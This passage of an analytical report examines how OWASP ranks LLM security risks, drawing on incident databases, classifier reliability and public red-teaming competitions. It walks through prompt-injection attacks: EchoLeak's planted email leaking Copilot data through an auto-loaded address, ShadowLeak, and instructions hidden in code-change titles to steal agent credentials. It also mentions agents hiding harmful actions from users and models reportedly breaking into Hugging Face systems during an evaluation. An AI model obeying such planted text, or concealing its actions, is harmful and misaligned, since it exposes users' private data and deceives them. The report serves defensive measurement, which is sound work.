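correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of entries. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. The ten squared differences sum to 58, so the correlation is 1 − 348/990, or about 0.65. Nine categories on the web list continued from 2021 to 2025, counting software supply chain failures as the successor to vulnerable components. Their squared differences sum to 30, so the correlation is 0.75.

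The gap between 0.65 and 0.75 is too small to mean much with so few entries. Improper output handling, which fell five places, accounts for 25 of the 58 in the sum of squared rank differences. Removing it and renumbering the other nine entries raises the LLM correlation to 0.80, above the web list's. The lists differ more clearly in the time between editions, which was four years for the web list and less than two for the LLM list.

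The comparison is even harder because OWASP began weighting the vote with incidents in 2026, so some of the movement could come from the new input rather than from a change in the risks or in practitioners' opinions. The clearest effect of the incidents, Misinformation's rise of two places, accounts for only 4 of the 58. Separating the causes properly would require comparing the 2026 vote alone with the 2025 list.

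The order was already unstable when it depended on practitioners' judgement alone. Eight entries appear in both the 2023 and 2025 lists if denial of service is matched with unbounded consumption and overreliance with misinformation. When these eight are ranked among themselves, the correlation between the two years' rankings is only 0.43, and it is the same without those two doubtful matches. Denial of service was fourth in 2023, and its successor, unbounded consumption, was last in 2025 and sixth in 2026. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth in 2023 to second in 2025 and was still second in 2026.

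Changes in the technology could explain some of this. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a password management company, told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. That fits the rise of excessive agency from eighth to sixth to third. It explains less about unbounded consumption, which probably fell and recovered partly because its definition changed twice. According to Invicti, OWASP also widened the scope of prompt injection, data and model poisoning, hidden context exposure and improper output handling in 2026. An entry can therefore keep its name and rank while covering a different set of flaws, and a rank correlation doesn't detect that change.

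## What public records of AI incidents count

OWASP's 2026 incident count draws on vulnerability databases and an AI harm database. The vulnerability databases list flaws that somebody found in a product, even if nobody exploited them, while the harm database lists things that went wrong in public, whether or not a security flaw played any part.

The choice of source can move a category from one end of a ranking to the other. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 GitHub security advisories into OWASP's LLM categories, and none concerned misinformation. Misinformation is the most common hazard in *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language model applications.

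### What gets into each source

| Source | What gets in | Who supplies it | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE records | Flaws in specific products | Software makers, researchers, bug bounty firms | Online services and companies' own applications |
| GitHub advisories | Flaws in open-source packages | Maintainers and researchers | Closed software |
| AI Incident Database | Harms that the media covered | Members of the public and experts | Events that nobody noticed or wrote about |
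| OECD monitor | News stories that software labels as incidents | Automated collection | Events outside the news |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case studies of attacks on AI systems | Companies and researchers | Repeats of familiar attacks |

A flaw gets a CVE record only if an authorised organisation assigns it a number. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* include software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and bug bounty firms among the organisations that can do this. If a supplier lacks that authority and won't request a number, whoever found the flaw can apply to MITRE. Even so, a flaw in an assistant that a company built for its own staff will seldom get a record.

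The rules for counting AI flaws are unsettled, even for products. Minutes of the board that oversees the CVE programme describe a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive a CVE number. According to AVID, a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, the definition of an AI vulnerability is still evolving.

MITRE's catalogue has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since 2024. In mid-November 2026, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), linked only 29 vulnerabilities to it. One was in an Amazon toolkit for agents, where a crafted prompt could bypass the human approval step and run code. Under the entry's guidance, a different CWE may suit indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious text comes from a third party's document or web page. The attack in the supplier's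 brochure was indirect, so a count of vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 might miss it even if somebody recorded it correctly.

Severity data are also becoming sparser. NIST announced in April 2026 that it would stop trying to analyse every CVE record. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), it now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in federal systems or critical software. A flaw in a small agent library will often meet none of these criteria, so its severity score will be left to whoever published the record.

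The AI Incident Database, which TIME reporter Booth (2026) describes as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, depends on media attention. MIT, whose researchers analyse the database, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that the reports vary in quality. The database groups reports about the same event, so an incident in which OpenAI's models reportedly broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation has 12 reports but counts once. Famous cases are still much more likely to be included in the first place.

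OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects news automatically. It added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The monitor classes a dispute over Meta's use of copyrighted works to train a model as an AI incident because it involves an alleged violation of intellectual property rights. That entry makes sense for a policymaker, but it doesn't clearly fit any of OWASP's ten categories.

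MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. One good case is enough to illustrate a technique, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how often attackers use it. According to Anti-Corruption Report, MITRE opened a site in April 2025 where companies can report AI incidents confidentially. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise hide, but it also keeps the details out of public counts.

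One developer that publishes openly can dominate a small collection of incidents. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, gathered 24 incidents of agents misbehaving from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies anonymously shared only two more. A count by developer would make Anthropic look far worse than its competitors, mainly because it published more. The security vendor Enkrypt AI warns of the same effect in its *Agent Incident Registry* (2026): "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

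### LLM software in GitHub's advisories

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories by keyword, because the advisories have no field showing whether a flaw involves an LLM. Terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" (a popular framework for LLM applications) matched 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 software packages. The team read each package's documentation and excluded 35 advisories for packages with no real connection to LLMs. They then drew 100 at random from the remaining 260.

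Two annotators independently assigned each of the 100 to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their differences by discussion.

| Category | Advisories (of 100) | OWASP's 2026 rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain | 44 | 4 |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 3 |
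| Prompt injection | 18 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | 2 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | 6 |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 10 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | 5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 9 |
| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | 0 | 8 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 7 |

Supply chain probably ranks first because the sample came from GitHub's advisories, which concern packages that other developers build into their software. A flaw in almost any of these packages is a supply chain risk for somebody. The next four categories are too close to rank, since a count of about 18 in a random sample of 100 typically varies by about four. Shifat and colleagues caution that the two zeros don't show that the risks are absent, because they may reflect what people report to GitHub. For example, a maintainer can hardly fix a chatbot's false answer by releasing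 a new version of a package.

Prompt injection comes third here, although OWASP's incident data put it outside the top ten, possibly because the annotators could give an advisory several labels, and did so for 37. Of the 18 prompt injections, 10 also involved excessive agency, 10 involved improper output handling and 7 involved both, so 13 involved at least one of the two. A classifier that had to choose a single category could put all 13 in other categories, leaving at most five under prompt injection.

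Code injection was the most common CWE label, applied to 24 of the 295 advisories, followed by command injection and deserialization of untrusted data with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness at the level of code and concluded that LLM software has familiar flaws.

They also found that the CWE labels leave out how an attack reaches the flawed code. In one advisory, an attacker could run code through a prompt template in spacy-llm, a library for using LLMs to process text. Its label, code injection, correctly identifies the defect but doesn't show that the attack travels through a prompt. In another case, an attacker's text influences the arguments that a model passes to a tool, and the tool runs them as a command. A developer who reads only the label would learn to clean the tool's input, but might not realise that the model had too much power to call the tool.

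MITRE has a label for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but it did little to fill this gap. The study lists every pairing of an OWASP category and a CWE that occurred at least four times, and prompt injection with CWE-1427 is not among them, so at most three of the 18 prompt injections carried that label. This weakens the finding that there are no new weakness classes, because that finding depends on publishers' labels, and publishers seldom used the one class specific to LLMs. The missing labels also suggest that poor recording helps explain prompt injection's low incident count, although OWASP's classifiers may have looked at more than the labels.

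### A dataset that counts attacks, flaws and test probes together

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is an open dataset that combines all the sources in the first table with vendors' threat reports, academic papers and the blogs of dozens of security companies. A June 2026 release had 7,725 entries. OWASP's collection has a similar number, 7,714, but OWASP's published descriptions don't name this dataset as the source, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

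An entry qualifies if it is a real attack or misuse, a published vulnerability, a research demonstration with a credible proof, or a reproducible red-team finding (one from a simulated attack). Only real attacks and misuse are incidents in the strict sense.

The dataset also has one entry for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's scanner for LLM weaknesses, and one for each attack plugin or strategy in promptfoo, another testing tool. A probe is an attack that the tool can try, and it can exist even if the attack has never had a victim. If garak's developers split one probe into five variants, the dataset could count four more incidents.

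In the following invented example, the order of three categories depends on which kinds of entry somebody counts.

| Category | Real attacks | Published vulnerabilities | Research demonstrations | Tool probes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 60 | 150 | 120 | 350 (1st) |
| Supply chain | 40 | 200 | 30 | 5 | 275 (2nd) |
| Excessive agency | 90 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 190 (3rd) |

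Without the probes, supply chain ranks first with 270, ahead of prompt injection with 230. Without the research demonstrations as well, prompt injection falls to last with 80. Counting only real attacks puts excessive agency first and exactly reverses the original order.

When a technology is new, researchers may show that an attack works long before anyone notices criminals using it, so a list that left out demonstrations could warn developers too late. But the number of demonstrations mostly measures what researchers find interesting. Each further demonstration of the same attack also counts as much as the first, though it adds little to the warning.

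The *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* dataset labels each entry as real-world, research, red-team and so on, so users can separate them. It also marks how carefully each entry was checked, from "curated" to "auto". Enkrypt AI's registry goes further by separately recording whether a real party suffered harm and how the event became public. It can therefore keep published vulnerabilities and research demonstrations while labelling them "no realised harm".

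*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* removes duplicates by merging two entries if they share a CVE number, a source's identifier or a web link, or if their titles are similar and their dates are within a year of each other. Two articles about one attack could meet none of these conditions and remain separate entries, while entries about distinct attacks could be merged because they cite the same round-up article. A merged entry keeps the highest severity and all the OWASP categories of its parts, so merging tends to raise the average severity and the number of categories per entry.

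### How reliably language models classify incidents

Few organisations can afford to have experts read thousands of incident reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of using language models instead. The tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database under five schemes, which cover the severity of harm, its cause, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, and the type of risk at two levels of detail.

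Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each incident, against which MIT compared eight models. For the two schemes with ordered ratings, it measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

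The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so confusing a 1 with a 4 counts nine times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2. Before the reviewers discussed their ratings, their agreement scored 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels and 0.31 for severity, which means their disagreement about severity was 69% of what chance would produce. A ranking that multiplied incident counts by such ratings would depend heavily on who did the rating.

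Several models agreed with the final answers on severity, cause and broad type of risk at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. They did slightly worse on the 24 detailed types of risk, but the difference was too small to mean much. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After MIT clarified the instructions for that scheme, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five schemes.

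Opus 4.6 had proposed the clarifications after MIT asked it to read the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Ten is also a very small sample. A classifier that gets eight of ten right could have a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%, at the 95% confidence level. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

MIT ran each model three times on every incident, and the same model's classifications also varied between runs. Average self-consistency was 94% for Opus 4.6 and 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model. If OWASP sorted its 6,639 records using language models with 94% consistency, roughly 400 records might change category in another run.

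Random classification errors partly cancel out, but a classifier that regularly labels prompt injections as leaked data will undercount prompt injections no matter how many records it sorts. OWASP could check for this by having people classify a few hundred of its records, chosen at random, and publishing how often the classifiers agreed with them in each category.

### The missing denominator

No one publishes how many LLM applications of each kind are running. Enkrypt AI says outright that its registry gives no deployment base rates, and none of the other sources can supply them. Without them, a rising count can hide a falling risk, as in this invented example:

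| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer-service agents running | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per 1,000 agents | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The number of incidents doubles while the rate per agent falls by 60%. A regulator might reasonably worry about the total, but a company deciding whether to deploy one more agent should care about the rate.

The denominator can also change the order of the categories, because different risks affect different kinds of application. Suppose a million chatbots cause 300 misinformation incidents in a year, and 20,000 agents with access to company systems cause 100 incidents of excessive agency. By count, misinformation is three times as common. Per 1,000 applications, the rates are 0.3 and 5, so excessive agency is about 17 times as likely to affect an agent as misinformation is to affect a chatbot. A single list can't rank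 these risks correctly for both people who build chatbots and people who build agents.

Counts of real incidents also lack a denominator. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, or 2.25-fold over the two years. If the use of AI grew faster than that, the rate per use fell. The OECD monitor offers a rough substitute for a denominator by tracking incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, although coverage of incidents has grown. But it depends on what journalists choose to cover, and a month with many product launches would lower it even if no product became safer.

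Even a complete census of LLM applications would not settle whether to count applications, requests or tool calls. An agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a day has far more chances to go wrong than an assistant that answers one question a week, yet each counts as one application. Companies that sell access to models could probably estimate requests and tool calls from their billing records. They would know less about what their customers' tools can reach, which largely determines how much damage an attack can do.

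### Reasons to keep quiet, and a duty to report

A software maker that publishes a flaw in its own product helps its customers but may embarrass itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal credentials from three AI agents that work on GitHub. Guan hid instructions in text that the agents read as part of their task, such as the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic paid Guan $100 and rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed sum.

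None of the three vendors assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Three working attacks on major companies' products therefore added no CVE records, and customers running old versions got no warning from vulnerability scanners. The Next Web points out that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws, which come from the model's behavior as much as from bugs in the code. That explains some of the silence, but a company able to score a flaw's severity could still have told its customers about it.

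Companies may be starting to disclose prompt injection flaws more openly. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had assigned a CVE number to a flaw in its coding agent that let a prompt injection run code and steal credentials. The CVE Program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Most of those flaws will probably be conventional bugs in other people's programs. If so, prompt injection's share of vulnerability records could shrink even as companies become more open about it.

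Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. This should improve the data where they are weakest, because the rule covers real exploitation and manufacturers cannot choose whether to report it. But the reports go to authorities, so they can improve a public ranking only if somebody publishes totals by type of weakness.

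As Constantin points out, the Act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A firm that sells an assistant would have to report an exploited flaw in it, but a customer that loses money because it connected the same assistant to its payment system with far too many permissions would have no duty under the Act to report that. Excessive agency often arises this way, so the new reports are likely to understate it compared with flaws in the product's own code.

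*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes what incident reports should include and what information developers and deployers should keep for investigators. A report meant for ranking risks could be fairly short, but it would need to state whether the event was an attack, an accident or a test, how any malicious text reached the model, what the model had permission to do, and how much the damage cost. If companies also reported how many similar applications they run, including those with no incidents, analysts could calculate an incident rate, at least for those companies.

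## EchoLeak: one attack that fits several categories

Even a detailed incident report doesn't settle which category an event belongs to. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could go in at least five. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the flaw.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot, and Microsoft's filter for such instructions misses them. When the employee later asks Copilot a question and its search retrieves the email along with internal material, the model follows the email's instructions and puts private data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loads that address automatically,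 as it would load a picture, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its servers in May. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on June 11, saying that customers needed to do nothing and that it knew of no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. However, no victim is known, so EchoLeak is a vulnerability that researchers demonstrated rather than an incident.

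EchoLeak had close predecessors. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made the assistant hide inbox data in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), the software developer Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

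According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US vulnerability database scored it at 7.5 (high).

### Which categories fit

Reddy and Gujral assigned each stage of the attack to OWASP's 2023 list for LLM applications. The table uses the 2026 names.

| Stage | Category |
| --- | --- |
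| The email's instructions get past the filter | Prompt injection |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering an internal question | Excessive agency |
| The answer contains an outside web address | Improper output handling |
| The answer presents that address as a picture to load | Sensitive information disclosure |
| A trusted Microsoft service passes the request on | Improper output handling, sensitive information disclosure |
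| The answer leaves out any mention of the email | Misinformation (then overreliance), improper output handling |

Some of these choices are debatable. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so excessive agency may not apply. Reddy and Gujral object that Copilot mixed an outsider's email with internal material, but somebody who thinks an office assistant has to read both would not use this category. Misinformation is a poor fit under the 2026 definition, because everything in Copilot's answer might be true. The 2026 list also has an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which covers planted text that a search returns to the model. With that entry in place of misinformation, EchoLeak still fits five categories, which rank first, second, third, ninth and tenth.

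A similar attack can fit a different set of categories. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, a crafted email contained instructions for ChatGPT's research agent to find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. Both attacks began with an email and ended with leaked data, but in ShadowLeak the data left when the agent used its browser, whereas in EchoLeak it left when an employee's software displayed an answer. ShadowLeak therefore fits excessive agency better than EchoLeak does, and fits improper output handling less well. Because the request came from the provider's servers, the victim's own monitoring might have recorded nothing.

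The categories also overlap in OWASP's text. NTTデータ先端技術 quotes an example from the 2026 entry on prompt injection, in which text planted in a support ticket makes a user's model act with "its own elevated credentials" and copy out whole code repositories. The example involves excessive agency and disclosure as well as injection. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a "vector" to harms that include sensitive information disclosure, so the first entry on the list can lead to the second.

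### Filing by cause, by consequence or under everything

Public records of EchoLeak describe the flaw differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its type as command injection, which is the cause, while the title of Microsoft's advisory, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", names the consequence. The advisory's one-sentence description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, includes both the cause and the consequence. Aim Labs used its own name, "LLM Scope Violation", which matches none of OWASP's categories. A classifier could therefore file the flaw under prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure, depending on which words it relied on.

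For a single flaw this hardly matters, but in a large collection it can decide the order. Suppose a database holds 100 events of four types (the figures are invented):

| Type of event | Events | Cause | Consequence | Every category that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text makes an assistant leak data through an unchecked answer | 40 | Prompt injection | Disclosure | Prompt injection, output handling, disclosure |
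| Planted text makes an agent with too many permissions delete files | 20 | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | Prompt injection, excessive agency |
| An assistant with too much access shows data to the wrong employee | 25 | Excessive agency | Disclosure | Excessive agency, disclosure |
| A web page runs a model's output as code | 15 | Output handling | Output handling | Output handling |

OWASP has no category for destroyed data, so the second row is hard to classify by consequence. Excessive agency is the closest category. The last column of the next table gives each event one point, split equally among the categories that fit.

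| Category | By cause | By consequence | Under every category | One point, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 60 (1st) | 0 (4th) | 60 (2nd) | 23.3 (3rd) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 0 (4th) | 65 (1st) | 65 (1st) | 25.8 (2nd) |
| Excessive agency | 25 (2nd) | 20 (2nd) | 45 (4th) | 22.5 (4th) |
| Improper output handling | 15 (3rd) | 15 (3rd) | 55 (3rd) | 28.3 (1st) |

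Three of the four categories rank first under at least one rule, although the events are the same under every rule. OWASP's real incident data most resemble the second column, with disclosure near the top and prompt injection outside the top ten. Classifying incidents by consequence would produce that pattern even if nobody defended against injection. It would also weaken the apparent agreement between the vote and the data on sensitive information disclosure, because some incidents counted as disclosure would really be injections.

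Counting an event under every category can help a team decide what to fix. If each flaw was necessary to the event, a category's count is the number of events that a complete fix would have prevented. That number is 60 for prompt injection and 55 for output handling. The total exceeds 100 because some events are counted twice, so the benefits of the two fixes can't simply be added. Fixing both flaws would have prevented 75 events, not 115, because 40 events needed both.

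### Entry points, amplifiers and impacts

The 2026 edition includes a diagram that reflects these differences. Eric describes it as three concentric rings. Attacks move inward from the outer ring, which contains the ways into a system, through a middle ring of amplifiers, which make a successful attack worse, to the final impacts at the centre.

The four amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Each has a dashed outline because it belongs in more than one ring. For instance, excessive agency can also be an entry point when an agent calls a tool that an attacker has compromised. Supply chain attacks start in the outer ring, though according to a caption some cause an impact directly. Prompt injection and poisoning presumably start there too. That would leave sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption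 and misinformation as the three impacts.

EchoLeak passes through all three rings. The email is the entry point, the retrieval and the unchecked answer are amplifiers, and the disclosure is the impact. In simplified form, the chance that such an attack succeeds is

P(the model obeys the email) × P(it can reach private data, given that it obeys) × P(the data can leave, given both).

With invented values of 20%, 50% and 30%, the chance is 3%. Halving any one value reduces it to 1.5%, so this attack alone gives no reason to rank one stage above another. The number of other attacks that depend on each stage, and how much work it takes to make each stage less likely, could justify an order. Entry points and amplifiers can therefore share a ranking, provided that it is based on how much harm a fix would prevent.

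Impacts don't fit into that ranking because disclosure is the result of the formula's multiplication, not one of its factors. Putting it on the same list is like ranking speeding, missing seat belts and head injuries as dangers on the road. All three matter, but a driver can act directly only on the first two. The distinction isn't absolute, since a model can also reveal personal data from its training without any attack, and developers can prevent that by removing the data first. That wouldn't work for an assistant like Copilot, which needs access to private data to be useful.

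Eric goes further and concludes from the diagram that there is no standard answer to which of the ten to fix first. The defender works from the centre outward, first deciding which impact the system can't tolerate and then what each ring has to stop. A hospital that can't tolerate a leak and a start-up that can't afford a huge computing bill would start from different impacts, so the published order can't be right for both.

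The amplifiers also rank low in the 2026 order, where three of the four take the last three places. This may be because people remember and report how an attack began and what harm it did more than the steps in between. If so, the ranking undervalues the stages that developers can most easily change.

### Would root causes solve the problem?

The web list had a similar problem, which is one reason its leaders prefer categories based on root causes to those based on symptoms. In 2021 they renamed "sensitive data exposure" to "cryptographic failures", but the LLM list still ranks almost the same symptom second.

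If OWASP applied the web list's rule and removed the three impacts from the LLM list, leaks caused by injection could no longer be hidden in a disclosure category, which would be an improvement. But EchoLeak would still fit four of the remaining seven entries (prompt injection, excessive agency, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling), so somebody would have to decide which one to count as the cause.

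EchoLeak may have no single root cause. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack "fails by design" if the assistant never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They also expect that strict limits on which sites the answer can contact would stop the automatic leak. If either change would have been enough, there is no reason to call one missing safeguard the root cause rather than the other. However, they tested none of these defences, and their summary table, unlike their text, marks restricting the assistant to internal sources as insufficient against the automatic leak.

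Looking for a deeper cause doesn't help much either. EchoLeak's root cause is arguably the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data, but every LLM application has that flaw, so it can't be used to tell which applications are worse. Application developers can't repair it either, though they can repair the weaknesses around the model. The web list prefers root causes because developers can use them to decide what to fix, and in this case that reason would favour the amplifiers.

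Willison suggests looking at combinations of features instead of single categories. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would both fall under that heading. It also describes the danger better than any single category, because the danger comes from combining three features that an office assistant may need to be useful. This approach is hard to apply generally, since ten categories form 120 possible groups of three, but a list could include the few combinations that recur.

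Web attacks have several stages too. Reddy and Gujral also mapped EchoLeak to the 2021 web list, where it fits five categories, including injection and broken access control. Such overlap does less harm to the web ranking because OWASP counts tested applications rather than events, so an application with five flaws rightly adds to five rates. An LLM list could do the same by testing whether an assistant follows planted text and, separately, whether its answers can trigger requests to outside sites. Much of the trouble with overlap therefore comes from counting incidents and would shrink if OWASP had a reliable test for each weakness.

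### Overlap in a list for awareness

If the list exists mainly to teach, overlapping categories may be an advantage. A developer who reads the entries on prompt injection, excessive agency and output handling learns three places to interrupt an attack like EchoLeak. Under a stricter classification, the attack would fall into one category, and the developer might learn only one of those places. An article that SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP describes the overlap as something the 2026 guidance emphasises.

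Eric's experience supports this defence. Before opening the 2026 list, Eric wrote down the three most important risks he could remember: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much. These matched four of OWASP's entries. Eric had not thought of supply chain attacks, poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation or vector weaknesses. One blogger's exercise is slight evidence, but it shows how a list can alert readers to risks they had missed, even if its categories overlap and its order is wrong.

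The defence justifies the list's ten categories better than their ranking. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's top-ten lists are also meant to help people prioritize their security work, and the order matters for that purpose. A team that works down the 2026 list from the top will reach improper output handling last, even though checking Copilot's answers for outside addresses could have prevented the EchoLeak data leak.

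## Measuring prompt injection in tested systems

A test for prompt injection would let OWASP publish an incidence rate, as it does for web weaknesses. But large public tests suggest that this rate would depend mostly on how many attempts the testers make, and would be close to 100% with enough of them.

### A competition in which every agent failed

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, held a public competition to attack AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, a medical assistant had access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had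 to make it reveal someone else's record.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. All 22 models failed repeatedly, and each showed every target behaviour at least once. A yes-or-no test would therefore have given the same result for all of them.

The models still differed in how easily they failed. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With a single attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. Claude models resisted best in the competition, but more capable models were not reliably more robust.

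Direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent, had an average success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks hidden in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar contrast in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. The competition's average for both routes, 12.7%, is nearly four times the 3.4% above, probably because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, which can contain several attempts.

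In a follow-up competition that used only indirect attacks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its answer gave the user no hint that it had done so. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini.

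Opus 4.5 held out in 24 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts in total. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, but they could have come from the same few scenarios, so nobody knows whether Opus 4.5 would have held out for longer in those 24. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to this kind of attack, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

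### Why a yes-or-no finding fits poorly

Unlike the web shop's SQL injection, a prompt injection may fail 99 times and work on the hundredth. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
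| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each prompt injection attempt against an application has a 1% chance of succeeding, a tester who tries ten times will probably report that the application is sound, and one who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly report that it is vulnerable. Both would be reporting honestly, but an incidence rate that pooled their results would partly measure how many attempts each tester made.

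Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a language model classified 19.6% of the runs as compromised, while a rule-based check found 15.4%. In the follow-up competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its success rate was 8.5% because an attack counted only if the model also hid the action, which it did about half the time. A company worried about theft might prefer to count every harmful action, hidden or not.

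When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Because a successful attack may not work again, repairs are hard to verify. An attack that works half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures in a row after a repair are good evidence that the repair worked. For an attack that works 1% of the time, equally good evidence takes about 345 failures in a row.

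### How real attempts depart from the formula

Real success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. In a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, with *p* at 4.7%, gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

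The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in half of the scenarios and succeed on 10% of attempts in the other half. The average success rate is 5%, for which the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts. The real figure is 50%, because repeated attempts don't help in the scenarios where attacks never succeed.

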